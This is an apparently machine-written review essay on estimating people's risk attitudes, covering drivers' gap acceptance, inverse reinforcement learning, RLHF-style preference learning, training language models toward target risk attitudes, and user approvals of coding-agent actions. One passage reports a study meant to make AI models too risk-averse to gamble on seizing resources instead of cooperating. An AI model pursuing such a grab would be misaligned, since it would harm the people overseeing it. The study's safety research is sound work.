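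They did not directly compare the two methods because participants tended to change their driving style between sessions to do better. The method also assumes a fixed envelope, but people may revise their expectations as they watch the leader. An envelope estimated in one session may therefore be out of date by the next.

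## Stated preferences, comparisons and choices given to an AI

A self-driving car has to infer another driver's attitude to risk from how that person drives. An AI system that works through language has more evidence, because its users can compare options, write instructions, or provide a list of their past choices.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Much of what language models learn about people's preferences comes from comparisons between responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, developers fine-tune a language model on good examples. Second, the model writes several responses to each prompt, people mark which they prefer, and developers fit another model, called the reward model, to those comparisons. Third, developers train the language model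 to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model normally follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference between two responses' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first to the second. Fitting the model finds the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. Suppose an agent can either pay an invoice at once or ask the user first, and 80 of 100 raters prefer asking. In the best fit, asking scores ln(80/20) = 1.39 higher than paying. A neural network calculates each score from the text, so comparisons about invoices also affect the scores for similar requests.

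In the third stage, developers maximise

average reward − λ × (distance from the original model).

The distance, called the KL divergence, measures how far training has changed the probabilities of different responses. The best solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the original model paid and asked equally often and λ is 1, the trained model asks 80% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred asking. If λ is 0.1, the odds in favour of asking are about a million to one. Training can therefore make a model almost always do something that a fifth of raters reject.

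Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It uses the same formula to train the model so that the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is higher than in the original model.

Comparisons reveal only differences between scores. *PerSPL* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so scores for different prompts aren't comparable. A user may prefer paying by bank transfer to paying by card, and prefer deleting old photos to deleting old emails, without wanting an agent to do any of these things unasked. To learn the user's risk threshold, developers need comparisons in which one option is to ask or do nothing.

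### Raters with different thresholds

The standard reward model gives each response the same score for every user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. The standard model learns nearly equal scores for the two replies, which helps neither user.

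The same problem arises when raters have different risk thresholds. Suppose half the raters want an agent to act without asking only when the chance of a mistake is below 0.1%, while the other half set the limit at 10%. For every action between those limits, half the raters prefer acting and half prefer asking. A reward model that can fit the data closely scores the two options equally, which gives the agent no basis for choosing between them. If the model's scores instead have to change smoothly with the logarithm of the risk, and the examples are spread evenly around 1%, the model puts the threshold at 1%. That is ten times too high for the cautious raters and ten times too low for the others.

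When raters split unevenly, the trained agent can follow the majority's preference almost every time. If 60% of the raters are cautious, asking scores 0.41 higher than acting throughout the disputed range. With λ at 0.1 and an original model that acted and asked equally often, the trained agent asks 98% of the time in that range, which means constant interruptions for the 40% of users who would rather it acted.

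Developers also cannot detect the problem from the pooled comparisons, because a 60–40 split could equally come from identical raters who answer inconsistently. To tell the difference, they need to know which comparisons came from the same person. The same difficulty arises with drivers who are each observed only once at a junction.

### Personalised preference learning

Several methods from 2026 use a separate reward function for each person or type of person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but assumes a population of types, each with its own scores. It examines whether one model can infer a new person's scores from a handful of their comparisons.

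*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) models the preferences of users who have already finished a session as a mixture of several groups, each with a bell-shaped distribution, and uses this mixture as the first estimate for a new user. Each choice the new user makes then shifts the estimate within every group and changes how much weight each group gets. This is again partial pooling, but with several population averages instead of one. Suppose cautious and bold users are equally common, and 20% of cautious users and 80% of bold ones would approve a certain action. If a new user approves it, the probability that they are bold is 80%. If they then approve a second action with the same approval rates, the probability rises to 94%, and if they refuse it, the probability returns to 50%.

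The method also chooses which pair of options to show next, and will show a worse pair now if the user's answer should lead to better pairs later in the session. Zhu and Gu found little benefit in planning ahead when the only aim was to estimate a threshold. Planning is more useful here because the user has to put up with poor options while the system learns.

An unusual user may resemble none of the earlier ones. As a safeguard, the method uses its model of the population only while that model predicts the choices of users who have already finished better than learning about each user from scratch. Because the test covers only those past users, it protects against a bad population model more than against a new user who is unlike any of them.

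*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) compares a new user with individual earlier users rather than with groups. The method starts by giving each earlier user equal weight, asks the new user the comparison question expected to reveal most about whom they resemble, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

The available data limit how well anyone can test such methods. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses two common datasets, one with 1,287 users but only six conversations each on average, and the other with about 3,750 comparisons per user but only 40 users. Both record which text people prefer, so a method that does well on them may still be poor at inferring how much risk someone will let an agent take.

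### Thirteen choices or a written prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two ways for people to tell an AI agent their attitude to risk. They recruited American adults online and had them choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, for instance because one lottery was plainly better. Five were hard, and six tested for the kind of inconsistency Allais described. While still able to see their own choices, participants then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an agent that would choose lotteries for them.

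Participants then made 13 new choices. The new pairs resembled the old ones in structure, but two had stakes ten times as high, and the Allais-type pairs had different probabilities and no longer included a sure prize. The researchers did not mention that they would use these answers to score the agents, so participants had no reason to imitate their own instructions. Each person's bonus depended on one randomly selected choice, which could be one made by an agent, so people had a reason to write useful instructions. The analysis covers 267 people and excludes 23 who had pasted text into their instructions and six whose instructions contained no information about their preferences.

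The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. One received the participant's 13 choices and another received the written prompt.

| Information about the participant | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The participant's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
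| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using a standard economic model instead of Claude | 75% |

Two choices from the hard or Allais-type pairs were enough to match the written prompt. Choices from easy pairs were less useful because nearly everyone answers them the same way. The economic model in the last row estimates one risk-aversion parameter for each person and adds a logistic choice rule. Claude did about as well as this model, so it seems to have made good use of the choices, but it did not find anything in them that the model missed.

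The gap between choices and prompts is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small, at three percentage points, or less than half a question out of 13. The two agents disagreed on about 25 of every 100 new choices. The agent with the choices was right in roughly 14 of those cases and the agent with the prompt in 11. The written prompt produced two-thirds of the improvement that the 13 choices did over knowing nothing about the participant.

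Choices worked better for 46% of participants and prompts for 28%, while the two tied for 27%. Much of this difference between people could be luck, because there were only 13 questions each. Suppose everyone were alike, with the agents disagreeing on a quarter of all questions and the agent given the choices doing better on 56% of those. We would still expect choices to work better for about 47% of people and prompts for 31%, with 22% tied.

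Ellis and Huang also asked participants to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that did better, not significantly different from guessing (p = 0.133). Most people picked the agent they expected to do better, but they expected a much larger difference than there was. However, if luck decided which agent did better for a given person, nobody could have predicted it, so the result may be weak evidence about how well people understand themselves.

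The evidence of a real difference is better among people who make Allais-type choices. For example, someone may prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, so expected utility theory predicts the same preference in each. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals per person. Choices outperformed prompts by about one percentage point among people with no reversals, which could be chance, and by an estimated seven points or so among people with all four. People can write down a simple rule they follow, but may not realise that they treat certainty as special.

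The prompts Claude wrote suggest that the weakness lay in how people wrote, rather than in using words at all. Given the same 13 choices and the same instructions as the participant, Claude wrote prompts that predicted 73% of new choices, about as well as the choices themselves did. Its prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. They used "expected" and "value" seven times as often, while people more often wrote "highest" and "chance". Because Claude's prompts summarised observed choices, they do not show that a person could state their attitude equally well without making any choices first.

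Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got similar results, except that GPT-5.4 predicted only 71% of choices using prompts it had written, compared with 74% using Claude's. When the models had both a written prompt and a record of the person's past behaviour, and the two pointed to different choices, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. A user whose instructions contradict their past behaviour may therefore get different decisions depending on which company's model they use.

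### Can lottery choices guide other decisions?

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue against calibrating agents to people's choices between lotteries. They say that training an agent by imitation requires records of actual behaviour, prompting requires people's descriptions of themselves, and preference learning usually requires choices between hypothetical options. They consider hypothetical choices the least trustworthy of the three as evidence of people's attitudes to risk.

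One reason is that people misjudge how they would act with real money. In a 2002 experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, participants were more cautious when they would actually receive the payoffs. Raising the real stakes made them more cautious still, but raising hypothetical stakes made little difference. Economists usually deal with this by picking one of each participant's decisions at random and paying out its result. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a company setting up an assistant for a new customer is unlikely to do the same.

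The other reason is that people's measured risk attitudes depend on what they are asked and how. People demand more to give up a lottery than they would pay to obtain it, and their attitudes appear to change with the size of the payoffs, the probabilities, and whether the wording mentions gains or losses. Different methods also rank people differently, so developers can't apply a single correction, as they could if every method only made everyone look a little more cautious.

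Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer records of real decisions of the kind the agent will make. An investment assistant, for example, could learn from the user's past trades. But the user may never have considered most of the shares on sale at the time of a trade, so these records don't show that the user rejected every share they didn't buy.

When no such records exist, the paper recommends asking people how willing they are to take risks, from 0 to 10, and sorting them into five classes. In its example, an assistant gets the most cautious travellers to the airport six hours before an international flight, average ones three hours before, and the boldest one hour before. It can then adjust these times as it learns about a user's travel, without changing how it handles their investments. Answers to the question rank people and are more stable than behaviour in laboratory tasks, but they don't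 show how many hours to allow for someone who answers 7. The times in the example are illustrations, and a developer would have to find the real ones by observing travellers.

The two papers address different questions, which is why they seem to disagree about whether lottery choices are worth collecting. Ellis and Huang used lottery choices to predict other lottery choices with a similar structure, and both sets involved real money. Clatterbuck and colleagues are concerned with unpaid choices and with using them to decide something else, such as when to leave for the airport. An agent could predict 74% of a person's lottery choices and still be very bad at booking their flights. Both papers support learning from decisions of the same kind as those the agent will take over.

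The two papers come closer to disagreeing about self-reports. Clatterbuck and colleagues trust general self-reports more than lottery choices, while Ellis and Huang found written instructions slightly worse than choices. But those instructions described how to choose between lotteries, which is harder than giving a rating from 0 to 10. Ellis and Huang did not give an agent such a rating, and Clatterbuck and colleagues did not test their five classes on users, so it is unknown whether self-reports or lottery choices would better predict decisions outside the laboratory.

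### Training a model towards a target attitude

An agent with no information about its user's attitude to risk still has to choose, and its choices follow a pattern. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. All twelve were risk-averse, and the most cautious was nearly four times as risk-averse as the least. The measurement is unusually direct for models whose inner workings are public, because a language model gives every possible next word a numerical score and picks one by a logistic choice rule. Researchers can calculate the advantage of option A over option B from these scores, while for a person they could only estimate it. The scores also changed when the researchers reordered the options or added a plainly inferior one, and these changes could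 tip a close decision.

The default can also depend on the stakes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the share of a gamble's average value that a model would give up for certainty. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, this share rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% at $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 and gave up about 8% at the highest stakes. A company that tests an agent with a small sum and then entrusts it with a large one may find it more cautious than expected.

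The easiest way to change a model's attitude to risk is to tell it to be bold or cautious. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. The score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 26 to 42 with an aggressive prompt and fell to 15 with a cautious one. With the same prompts, the score of Qwen2.5-MATH-7B rose from 28 to 33 and fell to 25. Prompts therefore shift models in the intended direction, but by amounts that vary between models. They can also fail to separate similar attitudes. In *AlphaAgents*, a system for picking shares, Zhao, Garber and colleagues (2025) found that agents with a risk-seeking prompt gave nearly the same output as agents with a risk-neutral one.

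Wang and colleagues also showed the models examples of choices that fitted a target attitude, but even 40 examples did not help. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, 13 choices clearly helped Claude Opus 4.5. This is probably because Claude is far more capable and had time to reason before answering, but no one has compared the models on the same task.

Training the models worked better. Wang and colleagues took six formulas for how people value money, ranging from strongly cautious to risk-seeking, and used each to generate choices between lotteries. They then used either ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the formula's choice, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to prefer that choice to the alternative. On new lotteries, the models made the target choice 58% to 97% of the time after fine-tuning and 85% to 98% after DPO. DPO did better in 32 of the 36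 combinations of model and formula. Perfect agreement was impossible because the generated choices included some randomness.

The models' new risk attitudes carried over to lotteries with four options, with 71% to 94% agreement, but hardly to risks that didn't involve money. On a questionnaire, the trained models differed clearly over financial risks but much less over risks in health, ethics, leisure and social life. Training a model on cautious bets is therefore unlikely to make it a cautious medical assistant.

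Buchanan and Foster tried to give Llama 3.1 8B an exact degree of risk aversion. They scored each investment as its average return minus β times its risk, and trained the model until the strength of its preferences between options matched the formula. With targets for β of 0.0001 and 0.0045, the trained models' choices on new menus implied values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both targets fall just outside the 95% confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard errors, although Buchanan and Foster write that they fall within them. The errors are tiny compared with the differences between untrained models. The new menus had the same format as the training ones, so this test shows precision but not the ability to generalise.

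Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to get a broader effect by describing a character instead of supplying correct answers. Their aim was safety. An AI that is cautious about its own resources should prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating to a slim chance of seizing far more. They valued a gain of x dollars at

u(x) = −exp(−0.01x).

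An agent that follows this formula values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it takes a sure $40 instead, but it takes a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. It values a 10% chance of any prize, however large, at no more than $10.54.

The researchers wrote descriptions in the first person, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", along with the formula. They put the description in the prompt of one copy of the model, then trained a second copy, without the description, to respond more like the first. The training questions were open-ended situations, with no menus of numerical gambles. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies directly on gambles with the correct answers.

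The method worked well on two Gemma models, which came to match their teachers, and less well on two Qwen models. The researchers then changed the format, for example by replacing probabilities with words such as "likely" or having the model act through a software tool. In these new formats, the best character-trained Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for copies trained on gambles. Each was the best of twelve versions, so the 90% and 95% figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. On the Gemma models, training on gambles did as well as character training or better.

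Character training also had unintended side effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious, turning down favourable gambles close to the point where it should have been indifferent. All four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. Stating the character as a fact ("I am risk-averse") worked better than stating it as a procedure ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control..."), and adding worked examples usually made the result worse.

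These methods each produce a model with one attitude to risk, so a company with many kinds of users would need many models. Liu and colleagues instead trained a single model with an adjustable setting. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so many good responses can make up for a few terrible ones. A model whose responses score 10 in 95% of cases and −100 in the other 5% averages 4.5, which slightly beats a model that always scores 4. Liu and colleagues maximised CVaR, which here is the average reward in the worst share α of responses. At α = 10%, the first model scores −45 and the second still scores 4.

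The model was trained with different values of α, each supplied as an input, so that whoever uses the model can choose a value later. A small added network uses α to adjust some of the model's parameters. This controlled the model's behaviour more reliably than stating α in the prompt. The adjustable model performed about as well as separate models trained for each value.

Somebody still has to choose α for each user, and an estimate from the user's own behaviour may not be suitable. A driver's α, inferred from how far they stay behind the car in front, describes how they weigh possible outcomes on the road. In Liu and colleagues' model, α describes how heavily training weights the model's worst responses, as judged by a reward model that may have been fitted to other people's pooled preferences.

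## Three methods applied to the same decisions

Suppose a camera films drivers waiting at a stop line to merge onto a main road. One driver refuses gaps of 3, 5 and 4 seconds, then takes one of 7. A gap-acceptance analyst records that this driver's critical gap lies between 5 and 7 seconds. An analyst using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for weights on danger and delay that would make the whole sequence sensible. An analyst using preference learning turns the sequence into four comparisons between waiting and going, in which the driver preferred waiting the first three times and going the fourth.

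### One formula for a single choice

If each driver faces only one gap, the three methods become the same calculation. The gap-acceptance analyst fits the logistic choice rule, with critical gap T and steepness b. The IRL analyst gives going and waiting the values Q_go and Q_wait, and uses σ for the influences that the camera misses. The preference analyst fits the Bradley–Terry model, with scores r_go and r_wait. In each case, the probability of going is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), where

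x = b(t − T) = (Q_go − Q_wait)/σ = r_go − r_wait.

Given the same decisions, all three analysts would fit the same curve. For two of the traditions, this also holds for sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust show that economists' dynamic choice models and maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used form of IRL, use the same formulas for choices and for the value of future options. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, add a transport model that treats a route as a series of choices between roads. They warn that a reward that reproduces today's trips may not predict how people would respond to a toll or a road closure.

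### What waiting costs

Suppose every gap is either short or long. Taking a short gap has an expected loss of 3 from a possible crash, taking a long gap has none, and each further gap the driver waits for adds a loss of 1. On a road where a fifth of gaps are long, waiting for a long one has an expected loss of 5, so the driver takes the short gap. Waiting for just one more gap and taking whatever comes has an expected loss of 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4, which is also worse than 3. On a road where half of gaps are long, waiting for a long one has an expected loss of only 2, so the driver refuses the short gap. The driver's threshold therefore differs between the two roads even though the losses from crashing and waiting are the same.

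A gap-acceptance study would find shorter critical gaps on the first road and might conclude that its drivers are bolder. In the classical models, the critical gap depends only on the driver, and traffic affects only how long the driver waits for a long enough gap. Abhishek and colleagues let the critical gap shrink with each refusal, so heavy traffic can shorten it, but only by making the driver refuse more gaps. The drivers in their model do not consider how long the next good gap will take to arrive. An IRL analyst derives the threshold from the driver's costs and the traffic. In the D/K rule, the cost of waiting, D, is 5 on the first road and 2 on the second. If the cost of a crash, K, is 30,000, the driver accepts a risk of up to 1 in 6,000 on the first road but only 1 in 15,000 on the second. The short gap carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, so the driver accepts it on the first road and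 refuses it on the second.

Noise makes the switch gradual. In maximum-entropy IRL, the value of facing a gap is

σ × log(exp(Q_go/σ) + exp(Q_wait/σ)),

and Q_wait is −1 plus the average of this value over the gaps that might come next. With σ = 1, Q_wait is −2.71 on the first road and −1.60 on the second, so the driver takes short gaps 43% and 20% of the time. Waiting costs less than in the noiseless version because something the camera can't see may make a later option more attractive.

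Drivers on motorway ramps have another reason to change their threshold: the lane ends. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020) describes earlier research in which drivers began to merge even when the gap was below the critical value. Researchers have allowed for this by adding the remaining distance to a logistic model. A planning model would produce the same effect without a separate term, since waiting becomes a worse option as the lane runs out. But a driver who starts to merge may also be testing whether the next car will make room, in which case the gap recorded on camera is smaller than the one the driver expects to use.

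The disadvantage of IRL is that the analyst must assume what drivers believe about the traffic. Suppose a driver on the second road wrongly thinks only a fifth of gaps are long and so takes a short one. An analyst who assumes the driver knows the true share will conclude that the short gap's expected crash cost is below 2, when it is 3. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without a model of the traffic, still make this assumption implicitly.

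In preference learning, people asked "go or wait?" have to imagine what will happen if they wait. The analyst can instead specify the outcome, for example by offering a short gap now or a guaranteed long gap after a stated delay. If someone would wait for two more gaps to avoid taking the short one, but not for four, they consider its danger as bad as waiting for somewhere between two and four gaps. Their beliefs about the traffic don't affect the answer, but the choice is still hypothetical.

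### Repeated refusals and mixed groups

The interval likelihood has one factor per driver, but the standard IRL likelihood has one per decision, so cautious drivers, who make more decisions, count for more. This weighting is correct if all drivers have the same costs. If their costs differ, the estimates shift towards those of the cautious drivers. Preference data taken from records of real decisions have the same problem, but a questionnaire that asks everyone the same questions does not.

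An analyst can solve the problem in any of the three methods by allowing for each driver's own threshold before combining the drivers. Driver i then contributes

Lᵢ = average over T of [P(first decision | T) × … × P(last decision | T)],

where the average follows the distribution of thresholds across drivers. Each driver again contributes one factor, however many gaps they refused. If the noise in each decision shrinks to zero, the product in brackets is 1 when T lies between the largest refused gap and the accepted one, and 0 otherwise. The average is then the share of drivers whose thresholds lie in that interval, which is exactly the traffic engineers' likelihood. Their method is therefore a special case of a choice model in which people differ but never waver.

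Ignoring differences between people causes errors even when everyone makes only one decision. Suppose half the drivers have a threshold of 4 seconds and half have one of 8, and each faces a single gap that is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 12 seconds. Nobody takes a gap below 4 seconds, half take gaps between 4 and 8, and everyone takes longer ones. The best-fitting logistic curve has T = 6 and b of about 0.9. It gives every driver a 71% chance of taking a 7-second gap, although half would always take it and half never would. All three analysts would misdescribe every driver. The gap-acceptance analyst would infer that drivers are hesitant and have a threshold of 6 seconds, the IRL analyst would infer a lot of noise, and the preference analyst would give going and waiting similar scores.

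Because of this, a self-driving car on the main road may brake unnecessarily. Suppose a waiting driver has just refused a 7-second gap and the next gap is also 7 seconds. The pooled model still predicts a 71% chance that the driver will pull out, but the true chance is zero, because only cautious drivers refuse a 7-second gap.

### New traffic and new risks

An estimate that fits one setting perfectly may fail in another. In the noisy waiting example, an analyst could explain drivers' behaviour on the first road by giving waiting a fixed penalty of 2.71. The same penalty predicts that drivers will take 43% of short gaps on the second road, but the correct figure is 20%. An analyst who scores each action by the logarithm of how often drivers choose it will make the same wrong prediction.

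Rawat and Rust describe a whole family of rewards with this weakness. Let r be the true reward and h any function of the driver's situation. If future costs count in full, the analyst can replace r with

r + (average h in the next situation) − h in the current situation

without changing the predicted behaviour. The added terms cancel out over a sequence of decisions, but only while the average reflects the real traffic. When the traffic changes, they no longer cancel, and the predictions can go wrong. Watching the same people in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant, so recordings from both rush hour and midday should be more useful than twice as many from rush hour.

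Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a system until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. Rawat and Rust cite an experiment in which a simulated four-legged robot trained with GAIL failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. A robot trained with a method designed to separate the reward from the environment's effects learned to crawl.

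There is less evidence about people. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) found that IRL predicted the routes of Shanghai taxis better than conventional choice models, even for destinations that were not in the training data. The test covered new trips in the same city. Rawat and Rust attribute the success partly to road networks being predictable, since turning left always leads to the same street, and partly to the aim of matching recorded trips. Merging is less predictable because the outcome depends on other drivers. Tran and colleagues conclude that evidence from transport is still limited on transfer between networks and on the effects of actual interventions.

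It is even harder to predict what people will accept when the risk is of a new kind. A driver's critical gap of 6 seconds on a dry road does not show what gap they would accept on ice. An IRL analyst could raise the crash probability in the model, but the prediction also depends on whether the driver recognises the extra danger. A preference analyst can ask about ice directly, but people may not act on ice as they say they would.

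Larger stakes can also mislead. Singh and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin that shows this for models based on expected utility. Suppose someone refuses a coin flip that would lose them $100 or win them $110, and an analyst explains this with an exponential utility function. The fitted model describes the person's caution about small losses reasonably well, but it also makes the absurd prediction that they would refuse any coin flip that could lose them $770, however large the prize.

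The table compares the usual version of each method.

| | Gap acceptance | IRL | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Each driver's refused and accepted gaps | Sequences of actions and the traffic around them | Comparisons, with a record of who made each |
| Censoring | Uses an interval for each driver | Treats each refusal as a separate choice | Treats each answer as a separate choice |
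| Variation | Differs between drivers, fixed within each | One set of costs plus noise | One set of scores plus noise |
| What is learned | Critical gap in seconds | Relative costs of danger and delay | Relative scores of the options |
| Main way it fails | Waiting costs more or less in new traffic | Wrong beliefs look like unusual costs | Answers differ from real behaviour |

### Comparisons on traffic data

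No study seems to have applied all three methods to one set of merging decisions, but several have compared or combined parts of them. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, predicted whether drivers entering a roundabout would go ahead of a car already on it. They first applied IRL to driving that involved no such decision, to learn how drivers weigh speed, smoothness and safety. They used these weights to calculate the value of yielding, of going while the other car gives way, and of going but having to brake because it doesn't. They estimated the probability that the other car would give way from how long each car would take to reach the point where their paths cross. Finally, they fitted a logistic choice rule based on cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory.

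The combined model predicted 95.45% of decisions correctly, compared with 81.82% for a rule based only on the two cars' arrival times. These percentages match 21 and 18 correct predictions out of 22, so the difference may be as small as three cases. A neural network scored 97% when one-second clips from the same encounter could appear in both the training and test data, but 65% when all the test encounters were new.

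The fitted curve gives a 10% chance a weight of about 17% and a 90% chance a weight of about 76%, as prospect theory would suggest. However, Sun and colleagues did not test the same model with ordinary probabilities, so the model's advantage over the simple rule may come from the driving costs. Their printed formula also applies the weight for the other car yielding to the case where it does not yield. Unless that is a misprint, the estimated curve is hard to interpret.

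*Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (Mertens, Ruof and colleagues, 2024) used separate models for the decision and the driving. At a junction in Aachen, a small neural network predicted whether each driver would accept a gap, and a driver model trained with GAIL then predicted the car's acceleration. The network was right 94.5% of the time, against 86.0% for a standard gap rule from the traffic simulator SUMO. Part of the gain may come from the network's inputs, which included the waiting car's speed and position. These matter when a driver enters without stopping.

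The validation data covered only about six minutes of traffic. Each video frame counted as a separate case, so drivers who waited longer counted more. When Mertens and colleagues used both models together to simulate what would happen next, the simulation predicted the crossing order correctly for 83.6% of conflicting pairs. Accuracy probably fell because errors in predicted movement changed the later gaps. Mertens and colleagues did not test the model at a different junction, where a driver model trained with GAIL may do worse.

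*Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise separates the decision to merge from the path the car then takes. Its cost function includes a courtesy term for the extra cost a merge imposes on the driver already in the lane. Someone may refuse a gap that is safe for them because taking it would make another driver brake. An analyst who measures only the critical gap can't tell this courtesy from fear of a crash.

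Two studies tested models based on how people perceive and decide. In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), simulated drivers form beliefs about where the other car will go and respond to the perceived risk. The simulated drivers left gaps averaging 4.8 metres, compared with 4.5 for human drivers. The model gives all drivers the same beliefs and incentives, so the similar averages don't show that it can describe any one person.

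*Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) tests a model that combines noisy perception, evidence accumulation and reasoning about the other driver's intentions. The model matched or beat established data-driven models on several datasets. On the left-turn data from Zgonnikov and colleagues' simulator, its best version ranked an accepted gap above a refused one 97% of the time. The researchers also ran a harder test on the shortest accepted gaps and the longest refused ones, the decisions that a single threshold for everyone is most likely to get wrong. In this test, modelling how the other driver responds did not reliably help. Assuming instead that the other car would keep its speed gave significantly better predictions in 22% of comparisons and worse ones in 7%.

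### A combined design

A combined design would put the hierarchical threshold model inside a planning model. Each driver would have a personal penalty K for a crash, measured in units of waiting for one more gap. The planning model would calculate the penalty for waiting from K and the traffic, and the driver would usually go when the expected crash penalty was lower. K would vary between people and, to a lesser extent, between occasions for the same person. K would be the lasting trait, and the model would use it to predict the critical gap in seconds for each road.

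Suppose a short gap carries a crash risk of 1 in 10,000. A driver takes one on the road where a fifth of gaps are long, so K/10,000 is below 5 and K is below 50,000. The same driver refuses an identical gap on the road where half are long, so K is above 20,000. No fixed critical gap could explain both choices, and a researcher using the interval likelihood would probably delete the driver as inconsistent. The combined model can explain both, and treats them as interval-censored data that place K between 20,000 and 50,000. On a third road, where a tenth of gaps are long, anyone with K below 100,000 should take the short gap, so the model predicts that this driver will.

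To fit the model, the analyst would average each driver's decisions over the possible values of K, as in the formula for Lᵢ, so that cautious people would not get extra weight. This would require solving the planning problem for every value of K and every level of traffic. With only two actions, a computer could do this once for a grid of values and then look up the answers.

The data are harder to obtain because the design needs to observe the same drivers on several occasions and in different traffic, while roadside cameras usually film each driver once. It also needs an account of how drivers learn what the traffic is like. Comparisons in which the wait is stated could help, because they reveal the trade-off between danger and delay without depending on beliefs about the next gap. A developer could use them for a first estimate of K and then correct it as the person drives.

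Tran and colleagues propose dividing the work of modelling travel in a similar way. The analyst would specify which actions are possible, how the data were recorded and how travellers affect one another, and would keep the trade-offs interpretable. Machine learning would handle the scale of the network, the effects of context and the differences between people. The roundabout and Aachen models already combine a decision model with a driving model, but each uses one set of values for all drivers, so neither estimates an individual's threshold.

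## Deployed AI systems: what users' approvals show and whose threshold to apply

Coding agents write software, run commands and change files for developers. Many ask for approval before taking an action, and the answers form a record of the risks users accept and refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

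### Approvals as one-sided bounds

An approval shows at most that the risk of an action, as the user saw it, was within their threshold. Suppose a user approves three actions that have a 1 in 100,000, a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 5,000 chance of destroying their work. Their threshold is at least 1 in 5,000, but it could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. Another thousand approvals of the safest action would not narrow this down, because they would not show which risks the user would refuse.

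Refusals would supply the missing limit, but users refuse only three in every hundred requests, and some refusals have little to do with risk. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 67% were less likely to approve an action that did not fit the task. Users may therefore refuse a safe action because it looks pointless.

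The approval rate doesn't show how careful users are. If 3% of requests are dangerous, users who refuse exactly those approve 97%, but so do users who refuse 3% at random without reading any.

Users may not know what risk they are accepting. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval requests show commands but not their effects on files. Someone who approves a routine-looking command that deletes a folder has shown tolerance for the risk they imagined, which may be far smaller than the risk they took.

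### Why experienced users approve more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

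Some of this rise may occur because people who use automatic approval are more likely to keep using the product. Suppose 20% of new users always turn on automatic approval and the rest never do. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, it will make up 40% of the users who get there, even though nobody has changed their behaviour. Default settings also matter, because Claude Code at the time asked for approval unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic notes that some people may have changed them to suit preferences they already had.

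If individual users do change, they may be tolerating more risk, trusting the agent for better reasons, or paying less attention.

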